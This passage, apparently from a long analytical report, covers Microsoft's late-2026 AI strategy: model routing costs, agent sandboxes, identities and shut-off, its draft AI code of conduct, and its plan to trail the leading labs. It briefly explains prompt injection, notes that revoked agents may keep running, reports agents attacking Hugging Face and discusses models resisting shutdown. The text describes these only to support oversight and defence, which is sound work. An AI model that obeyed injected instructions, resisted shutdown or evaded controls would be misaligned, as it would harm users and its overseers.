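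The $2.05 figure is misleading, though, because a worse check makes the bill smaller. Faulty work that passes the check never reaches Opus 5.5, so the company saves the cost of a second attempt but gets a broken result that looks finished. If the check misses a quarter of failures, 9.2% of all tasks become hidden failures after the first attempt. Opus 5.5 would add another 2.4% if it solved its usual share of the tasks sent on to it. That makes 11.6% in total, compared with 8.7% for Opus 5.5 alone with the same check. A hidden failure would have to cost about $146 to cancel out the saving, but some coding mistakes cost far more.

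At work, the check is often a set of tests that the agent may have written itself. If the agent misunderstood the request, its tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. This kind of routing therefore suits jobs that already have good tests, such as converting code from one language to another.

The leftover tasks are also harder than average, and models tend to fail on the same difficult tasks. The pair would solve 87% of tasks if their failures were unrelated. If Opus 5.5 solved only 30% of the leftover tasks, the pair would solve 74%, and each extra task solved would cost $21. In the worst case, Opus 5.5 would solve everything that MAI Code 2 had solved and only 2.1 percentage points more. The pair would then do no better than Opus 5.5 alone, though still for less than half the price, and each extra task solved would cost about $110. A company in that position might do better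 to give the leftover tasks straight to a programmer.

Switching models partway through a job adds cost. Halfway through the 40-step job used earlier to explain token bills, the agent has built up about 50,000 tokens of history. Opus 5.5 can reread its own history for one cent, but if it takes over from another model, it must read that history as fresh input for 20 cents. That is small next to a $6 task but large next to a 31-cent one, so a router that switches back and forth can lose much of what it saves.

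### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a temporary virtual computer, where an agent can run code without affecting the machines around it. In the Microsoft Copilot harness, Microsoft runs the sandbox and the loop of steps, and the customer supplies the knowledge, skills and tools (Microsoft, *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026*, 2026). Customers who want more control can write their own agent software and run it as a "hosted agent" on Foundry or, in a limited preview, on their own clusters of machines.

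A sandbox can restrict which files an agent sees. An agent fixing a bug might get a copy of one project, so that a mistaken command to delete everything destroys only the copy. A sandbox can also keep credentials from the agent. If the agent needs a customer's record, the harness can add the database password, run the query and return only the result, so the agent never has the password and can't leak it.

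Network limits matter most when an agent reads text from strangers. A web page might contain a hidden instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address. Models can't reliably distinguish such text from their user's instructions, and attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. Egress controls, which Microsoft now offers for hosted agents, restrict outgoing connections, so they can block the transfer even when the model follows the hidden instruction.

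A sandbox can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs for its job. An agent that issues refunds needs access to the payment system, so it can refund the wrong customers even from inside a secure sandbox. An agent with permission to publish code could publish a secret with it. A faulty code change also causes harm later, after someone moves it from the sandbox into a product.

Agents need many connections to be useful, and Microsoft added more at the same event. New previews let Foundry agents draw on a company's Microsoft 365 content and business data, and a generally available tool connects them with agents outside Foundry. Each connection also gives an attacker another way to reach the agent or extract data.

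### Identities, logs, budgets and shut-off

Microsoft says customers have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. Some of the registered agents may do little work, but no IT department can keep track of thousands of agents by hand.

Agent 365 gives each agent an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins. An agent on someone's laptop often works through that person's account, so if it starts copying confidential files, the security team may have to lock out the employee to stop it. If the agent has its own identity, the team can restrict it without affecting the employee's access. The company can also give the agent fewer permissions than its owner has.

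Microsoft is extending these identities to agents from 11 other platforms, including those of Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI. Administrators can see who owns each connected agent and which tools it uses. On some platforms they can also see what someone asked the agent to do, what it did, which models it called and whether it succeeded. A company should check whether its own platforms provide these activity records, since a list of agents won't help much after an incident without them.

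To shut an agent off, an administrator can revoke its access. This blocks it from systems that check its Entra identity, but it doesn't necessarily stop the agent's software, which may be running on another company's servers. A login the agent obtained earlier can also keep working for about an hour unless the system rechecks it. Revoking access can't reverse what the agent has already done, such as making a payment or sending an email.

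Budgets deserve as much attention, because a stuck agent becomes more expensive with every step. The 40-step job costs $1.13 with Opus 5.5. If the agent got stuck and continued to 200 steps with its whole history, the bill would be about $12, more than ten times as much for five times the steps. Business Analytics, which Nadella compared to resource-planning software, tracks usage and forecasts spending. A company also needs a hard limit, because a forecast can't stop an agent that gets stuck overnight.

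InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists a standalone Azure AI Gateway among the announcements. A gateway sits between applications and models, so it is a sensible place to count tokens and refuse requests once a budget has run out. Foundry's own cost controls are in public preview.

The same recap describes identity, governance and cost controls spread across Azure, Foundry, Entra and Defender. To deal with this complexity, Microsoft shows the same risk information in several of its products. It is also adding ways to find "shadow" agents, which employees run without telling the IT department and which would otherwise be missing from the registry.

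A company that gets its models, router, activity logs and security tools from Microsoft also relies on Microsoft for evidence of how well they work. The Microsoft AI Transparency Initiative, which Nadella announced at Ignite, could reduce that reliance. Microsoft is working with more than 40 organisations on open standards that would make AI accountable and let outsiders verify claims about it. The standards are still a plan, and their value will depend on whether outsiders can test the systems or only read reports from the companies that sell them.

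### The draft Code of Conduct

Permissions and sandboxes limit an agent from outside, but Microsoft also wants to shape how its models behave. On 14 September 2026, it opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* with the post *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

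The draft sets up a chain of command: the code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds a product on the model), then the wishes of the user. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) examines this ranking for companies that plan to use the models. For example, if an airline restricts its assistant to travel questions, the model should decline a passenger's request for help with an essay, but it should refuse the airline's instructions to hide its actions from auditors.

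Several of the rules cover the same risks as the tools announced at Ignite. A company can pair each rule with a control that works even if the model breaks the rule.

| What the draft requires of a model | A control outside the model |
|---|---|
| Never resist interruption, correction or shutdown | Revoking the agent's access and stopping its software |
| Never disguise its record of actions or hide information from auditors | Logs that the harness writes and the agent can't edit |
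| Stop at an agreed point unless someone renews its authorisation | A limit on steps, time or spending |
| Use as few system privileges as possible | Narrow permissions for the agent's identity |
| Give no authority by default to web pages, files, tool results or other AI systems | Egress controls, which limit the damage if the model obeys one anyway |

Under the draft, a model must also fail its task if completing it would meaningfully violate the code. An agent that stops halfway may therefore be working as Microsoft intended. Hennis advises companies to explain this to their support staff before users start reporting it as a fault.

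The draft probably had little influence on the models released at Ignite. Microsoft said in September that it was not yet training models on the document. It promised a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. The draft also describes itself as a "north star" and doesn't guarantee how current models behave. Hennis, whose firm sells advice on AI governance, recommends treating it as evidence of what Microsoft intends. Customers can then test specific behaviour, for instance by telling an agent to stop after ten steps and checking whether it does.

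The code covers only MAI models, not the other models Microsoft hosts or uses. Routing a task to a different model can therefore change the rules as well as the price. In the earlier example, MAI Code 2 would make the first attempt under Microsoft's rules, and Opus 5.5 the second under Anthropic's. Decision 1.1, which doesn't carry the MAI name, may fall outside the code too. A company that needs the same limits on every attempt has to enforce them in the harness and the agent's permissions.

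### A dispute with Anthropic

The difference between the two companies' rules matters to Suleyman. In the week of the consultation, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that AIs are not conscious and that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. One argument for the concern about control is that a model trained to see itself as having interests may acquire a reason to resist shutdown. A rule against resisting would then conflict with other things the model has learned.

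One reasonable reply is that a model trained mainly to obey is only as safe as its rules and the people who give it orders, while a model with firm values of its own might refuse a harmful instruction that the rule writers didn't foresee. We would learn less from either argument than from comparing how both kinds of model respond to shutdown and abusive orders in tests they can't easily recognise as tests.

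Microsoft sells Claude models in Copilot and on Azure, but its code of conduct doesn't apply to them. If Suleyman is right about the danger, some Microsoft customers are already using models that could become hard to control. The tools in Agent 365 may be more useful than the code, because they also work with agents that use other companies' models.

### Suleyman's priority, and the evidence for it

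At the November launch, Suleyman told Reuters that his top priority was preventing AI from taking harmful actions and making sure it worked as intended, according to 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). He said recent security problems had made him focus more on safeguards. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 30 November, Suleyman told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

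Microsoft's launch post put low cost first, so it is unclear how this priority affects what the company does. A promise not to build models that can't be aligned also needs a test for alignment and someone outside the company to judge the result, because without them a developer can always conclude that its next model passes.

Suleyman has called for part of this. In September he told Herrera (2026, *Microsoft AI chief*) that the leading labs should coordinate by disclosing their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just gone further, committing to give independent evaluators permanent access inside the company, like that of employees. Suleyman named obstacles, such as finding a neutral evaluator and agreeing on what the work would involve. These difficulties are real, but Microsoft could start with a limited trial on one model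 while the labs and regulators work out a common system.

He also declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact between the labs. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. Microsoft was then finishing pre-training MAI Base 2, with nearly four times the compute of its predecessor. A company can consistently support deliberate pacing and keep scaling up its own models if it thinks they are still well below the dangerous level, but it would need to say where that level is.

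Microsoft has an established process for testing models before release. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company strengthened its pre-release reviews and rewrote its internal Responsible AI Standard, which now separates the duties of those who develop a system from the duties of those who deploy it. For the models it considers riskiest, Microsoft also uses a central team of professional testers who imitate hostile users, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

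Customers would expect to find a model's results in its model card. Microsoft published one in July for its first security model and another in August for MAI Code 1.1 Flash. Coverage of the Ignite launch focused on ability and price, and it is unclear whether each of the seven new models came with its own card.

For a coding agent, the most useful card would report how often the model obeyed instructions hidden in files, deleted something it shouldn't have, exceeded its permissions or falsely claimed to have finished. It would also need to give the number of tests, because a model that did nothing harmful in 300 test jobs could still have a true rate of harmful actions as high as 1%. At that rate, a company running 10,000 jobs a month could see 100 harmful actions. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 jobs without an incident. At MAI Code 2's average cost per task,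 those tests would cost Microsoft's customers about $9,300, and Microsoft probably less.

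## The plan to follow the leading labs by about six months

Microsoft's leaders have said more than once that they are content to reach a given level of ability some months after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because waiting makes a model cheaper to build. Between those statements, they also said that Microsoft must reach the frontier, the level of the world's best models. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft chose the delay or hasn't caught up yet.

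### Where the figure comes from

Suleyman gave the first version of this plan on 4 April 2025 in a CNBC interview, which NBC San Diego republished as *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. He said there were advantages to building models "three or six months behind", after others had gone first. He called this approach "off-frontier" and Microsoft's role "a very tight second". He said that building the best model first was very expensive and that Microsoft had no need to duplicate the work.

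This position was easy to hold at the time. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing general intelligence independently but gave it OpenAI's newest models for its products, so customers lost little if Microsoft's own models lagged. For example, Copilot gained a reasoning feature within weeks of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

Nadella gave the same range at the New York Times DealBook summit in November 2026. According to *Microsoft*, a news item in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, he said Microsoft deliberately keeps its models three to six months behind because such models are much cheaper. He considered this acceptable as long as Microsoft could create them with 5% to 20% of the computing power that the most capable models need. Claessens (2026), in *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient*, mentioned only a six-month delay.

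The figure is therefore Microsoft's own, and six months is the top of the range. Suleyman also said "six months" in Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* in June 2026, but he was referring to how long his team had taken to build its models. He said the models were "neck and neck" with the state of the art of a few months earlier.

### A year of aiming higher

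After the new OpenAI agreement of October 2025 lifted the restriction, Suleyman set a more ambitious goal of state-of-the-art models for text, images and audio by 2027. "We must deliver the absolute frontier," he said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (April 2026). In his June launch post for Microsoft AI, he wrote that the company was building "a superintelligence lab". In August, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, discussed building Microsoft's own frontier models in Foley (2026), *Microsoft 2.5*, and described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency, which Suleyman had already called critical in 2025.

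The statements are compatible if they concern different models. The coding and security models that Microsoft sells today can trail the leaders while the company aims to lead with MAI Base 2 and its successors. Nadella has also redefined "frontier" in terms of value for money. "Outcome per dollar is the frontier," he wrote in a post that Free Press Journal quoted in late November. By that measure, a cheap model can lead without being the most capable.

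A less flattering explanation is that Microsoft tried to reach the frontier, hasn't reached it, and now presents the gap as a choice. Its actions in 2027 should help settle this. If it catches up and still concentrates on cheap models for particular jobs, the delay was probably a choice. If it releases a large general model at a price like Anthropic's, Nadella's remark will look more like a description of a temporary weakness.

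### What a follower saves

A leading lab pays for the ideas that fail as well as the ones that work. If it tests five new training methods at $20 million each and one works, it has spent $100 million. A competitor that learns which method worked can spend $20 million, or 20% as much. If only one method in 20 worked, the competitor could spend 5% as much. Nadella's range also runs from 5% to 20%, though he may have arrived at it quite differently.

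The saving depends on how much the competitor can find out. Microsoft has benefited from Chinese developers' openness. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method that Microsoft adapted for MAI-Thinking-1, and Moonshot AI had shown that the Muon optimizer could work on a very large model before Microsoft used it for MAI Base 2. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about their methods. But competitors can learn even from a product announcement that a goal is achievable, so they waste less money on goals that aren't.

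Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, and newer chips make each calculation cheaper. If better methods cut the compute needed by two thirds every year, a follower that waited six months would need about 58% as much as the leader did. The compute needed would have to fall 25-fold a year for a six-month wait alone to bring it down to 20%. A follower that wants to stay within Nadella's range therefore has to find better methods of its own or build a model that does less. Suleyman's 2025 argument relied partly on the second option, since he said waiting let Microsoft concentrate on specific uses.

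In October, Suleyman told employees that MAI Base 2 outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). If MAI Base 2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, as estimated earlier, OpenAI's model took about 10²⁶. By this rough measure, MAI Base 2 slightly exceeded Nadella's limit of 20%, but OpenAI had already released GPT-6 by then. If GPT-6's base model took at least 25% more compute than GPT-5.6's, MAI Base 2 would be within the limit.

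Outsiders can't check the claim because, according to Suleyman, the comparison was confidential and drew on Microsoft's technical information about OpenAI's models. That information gives Microsoft an advantage, since few other followers can see so much of a leading lab's work.

Microsoft has given up distillation, the cheapest way to follow the leading labs. Its earlier Phi models learned from the outputs of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and MAI-DS-R1 was an adapted version of DeepSeek-R1, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. Without distillation, Microsoft can offer customers a cleaner legal position. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* contrasted Microsoft's licensed training data with Anthropic's billion-dollar copyright settlement.

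### What a follower gives up

A developer can charge a high price for a model until a competitor matches it. By the time a follower catches up, the leader has often released a better model, so the follower can rarely charge as much.

The leader also wins customers early, and they may stay. A company that has written its instructions, tests and tools around Claude needs a good reason to switch. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports from a September podcast that Nadella advises companies to use many models and depend on none. His test is to replace the underlying model and see whether the company's own evaluation results collapse. The advice is sensible, but it also suits a follower, which gains when customers can switch easily.

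Microsoft was early with Copilot, but Semafor's reporter pointed out that the best products then came from other companies: ChatGPT for consumers, Claude for coding and Cursor for developers. Suleyman responded to doubts about catching up by estimating that coding and reasoning models had reached less than 1% of their potential users worldwide, which would leave a late entrant plenty of room.

A leading lab with many users also sees more of its model's mistakes and can train on them. Suleyman told Semafor that, among the top labs, real-world use and benchmark performance are closely linked. Microsoft therefore needs people to use Copilot with its own models. It told employees in some divisions that it would cut off their access to Claude Code, partly to save money on tokens and to improve its own technology. Some of those employees resented the change.

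New kinds of failure usually appear first in the most capable models. Nadella compared agents that break into other systems to a database bug that loses data, and said a lab that finds such a bug should stop and fix it. A company that follows the leading labs can read about these failures and prepare for them before releasing a model of similar ability. But it learns only what those labs disclose, and its own model may fail differently.

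### How far behind Microsoft is

Microsoft's lag at a given level of ability is the time from when anyone first reached that level to when Microsoft did. Outsiders have to estimate the lag from Microsoft's comparisons with models whose release dates they know.

| Microsoft model | Rival model | Basis for the comparison | Apparent lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | 4 months |
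| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | Several published benchmarks | 6 months |
| MAI Code 2, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 96% of its average on four coding benchmarks | At least 2 months |
| MAI Base 2 during training, November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, late May 2026 | An undisclosed mix of reasoning tests | 6 months |

The two rows for MAI-Thinking-1 show how much its ranking depends on the test. Microsoft said the model was level with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* reported that it scored 97.0% on the AIME mathematics problems, compared with 99.8% for Opus 4.6, and that it trailed other models on graduate-level science and agentic coding. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, judged it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2 based on the published benchmarks. DeepSeek's model probably trailed the best American models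 when it came out, so by that comparison Microsoft was more than six months behind the frontier.

MAI Code 2's result looks much better, but the model might only match a much older rival on a harder benchmark such as FrontierCode 2.0.

Even an accurate benchmark score gives only a rough estimate of Microsoft's lag. If the best score on a benchmark rises by two points a month, a sampling error of four points changes the estimate by two months. The comparison also understates the lag if another lab reached the rival's level first. For example, if another lab had matched Opus 4.8's reasoning score in April, Microsoft would have been seven months behind the frontier in November.

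Release dates add another uncertainty. Labs finish and use their models before they sell them, so Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.8 before its release in late May. Microsoft's result came from a model still in training. If customers get that model in January, it will reach them almost eight months after Opus 4.8 did, even though Microsoft's researchers were only six months behind Anthropic's release.

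These comparisons are broadly consistent with Nadella's range, but they can't distinguish a lag of four months from one of eight.

### Why six months may come to mean more

If progress is steady, the gap in ability is the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. When progress becomes twice as fast, a model six months behind lacks what used to be a year's worth of improvement. Microsoft would have to cut its lag to three months to keep the gap the same. That would be difficult, since pre-training MAI Base 2 alone took more than five weeks and Microsoft was still training the model with Rocket in late November.

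The leading labs could pull further ahead if AI does more of the research. A lab can use its newest model to design the next one before selling it to anyone, so a follower that buys access works with an older model. The Stack observed that "hill climbing", Microsoft's name for its method, sounds less worrying than the "recursive self-improvement" that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about. Yet Abhijith (2026) reports in *Really, really nervous* that Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability in the week of Ignite, while Microsoft was itself racing towards the frontier.

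Followers can also gain time when leaders slow down. 林 reported that several leading labs announced slowdowns in September. If a leader stops for two months to fix a safety problem and Microsoft keeps working, the lag shrinks by up to two months even if Microsoft's methods don't improve.

### How much ability a task needs

The main argument for following is that most work doesn't need the strongest model. In an October podcast, Nadella said that models soon become so good at most business tasks that further improvement adds little (鲍, 2026, *微软CEO：微软也在混用廉价模型*). Open models or very cheap closed ones then take over those tasks. He expects the strongest models to keep a smaller high-end market, in areas such as scientific discovery.

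His example is Unilever, the consumer goods company, which first used leading models to work out a process that runs from a sales order to the customer's payment, then trained on the records of that work. It now uses a cheaper MAI model to process claims. This supports his argument as it applies to routine work, but Unilever still needed a leading model at the start.

Nadella returned to the subject in December with an essay called "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence". According to *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026), he argues that AI is already capable enough for much office work and that companies should ask how much intelligence a task is worth before they choose a model. In *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, Hunt (2026) found the argument strong but also convenient for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

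A company can test the argument by giving the same jobs to a stronger model and checking whether the results improve. They may not improve for sorting invoices, but they probably would for questions about a large codebase, given Opus 5.5's lead over MAI Code 2 on SWE-Atlas. A model that is good enough now may also not remain so, because a company that can hand over an hour's work today will want to hand over a week's work once a model can do it.

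The plan also assumes that the leading labs' models stay expensive. According to WinCentral, Claude Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Opus 4.6 on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent problems from real software projects, and cost about 39% less per problem, partly because it used 45% fewer tokens. Anthropic made that improvement in the roughly four months between Opus 4.6 and MAI-Thinking-1. By the time Microsoft could claim a model at the level of Opus 4.6, its customers could buy a better one for less than Opus 4.6 had cost. The leading labs also sell small models, some at the same list price as MAI Code 2 Flash.

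When mistakes are expensive, a small improvement can justify a high price. In the same tests, raising GPT-5.5 from medium to very high reasoning effort increased its success rate from 58.9% to 62.7% and the average cost per task from $0.98 to $2.25. Each additional solved task cost about $33. That is poor value for a quick script that a programmer can easily rerun, but very good value if a failure would delay a product by a day.

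### Depending on the leaders' models

A follower that sells finished products still needs the leaders' models for work its own models can't do. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, which he says was "heresy" inside the company (Parekh, 2026, citing The Information). Copilot now sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

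Microsoft had unusually good access to OpenAI's models in 2025 and still needed another supplier. If Anthropic raised its prices or kept its newest model for its own products, Microsoft would have to rely more on OpenAI or offer its customers less. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run into 2032, which limits this risk. The MAI models also improve its bargaining position, because a supplier can't raise prices as easily when Microsoft can do some of the work itself.

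Microsoft may not earn much from selling the models themselves. Nadella predicts a brutal price war in everyday AI, and says that Copilot already makes heavy use of cheap closed and open models. If he is right, prices for MAI models will fall along with everyone else's. The models would then help Microsoft most by cutting the cost of running products such as Copilot, whose customers pay for more than the model.

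### Spending and scarce chips

Following the leaders saves money on developing models, but Microsoft is still one of the largest spenders on AI. Fortune reported in October that the company planned about $170 billion of capital spending in 2026. The final pre-training run for MAI Base 2, estimated above at about $60 million, would be less than 0.04% of that. Experiments, staff and further training cost far more than the final run, but most of the $170 billion pays for capacity that also serves customers. Nadella said in September that Microsoft's capital spending supports OpenAI but is mainly for a broad market of other customers.

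Chips are scarce as well as expensive. In June Nadella described three competing uses for them: cloud customers, Microsoft's own software and research on MAI models. *微软CEO深度访谈* (卜, 2026) reports that Microsoft had refused to sell raw computing power to many new AI labs, although this would have been "easy money". Nadella expected leading labs to build their own data centres eventually, making them unreliable long-term customers. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July Copilot was getting chips before Azure's customers did.

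Under these conditions, Microsoft can use any chip it doesn't need for training to run Copilot, or rent it out. A model that is cheaper to run also frees chips every time someone uses it. Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by October, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy*, so saving $1 a month on each seat would be worth at least $360 million a year.

Microsoft already uses its MAI models in several products. At the June launch, Microsoft AI said its image model was running in PowerPoint and it was adding its transcription model to Copilot, Teams and its contact-centre software. It also reported that an MAI model tuned for Excel was comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient, though the efficiency figure is a projection based on list prices, according to a footnote. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the share of Copilot's work that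 its own models do, which would be the best measure of how far they have replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### What analysts make of it

Analysts who focus on customers' needs tend to like the plan. In June, Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* acknowledged that Microsoft was playing catch-up, but argued that its models had arrived just as companies were worrying about token costs, dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic, and poor returns. Smith gave a similar assessment of the Ignite launch on DevOps.com, which belongs to Futurum, another analyst firm. Such firms commonly have technology suppliers as clients, so they have some reason to be generous. Neither assessment reports a test of the models.

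Investors have been harder to convince. Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026) described both Microsoft and OpenAI as trying to catch up with rivals such as Google and Anthropic. Microsoft's shares had fallen 16% in the year to early June, and Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the investment bank UBS, doubted that enough customers had adopted Copilot to satisfy Wall Street. Keirstead advises people who trade the shares, so he judges growth against the share price and can be disappointed by a plan that is good for customers.

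*Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for an investment site, reports that the market also barely reacted to Suleyman's claim to have beaten an OpenAI base model with a quarter of the compute. One possible reason is that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion. If followers can match OpenAI within months at low cost, that stake loses value even as Microsoft's own models gain it.
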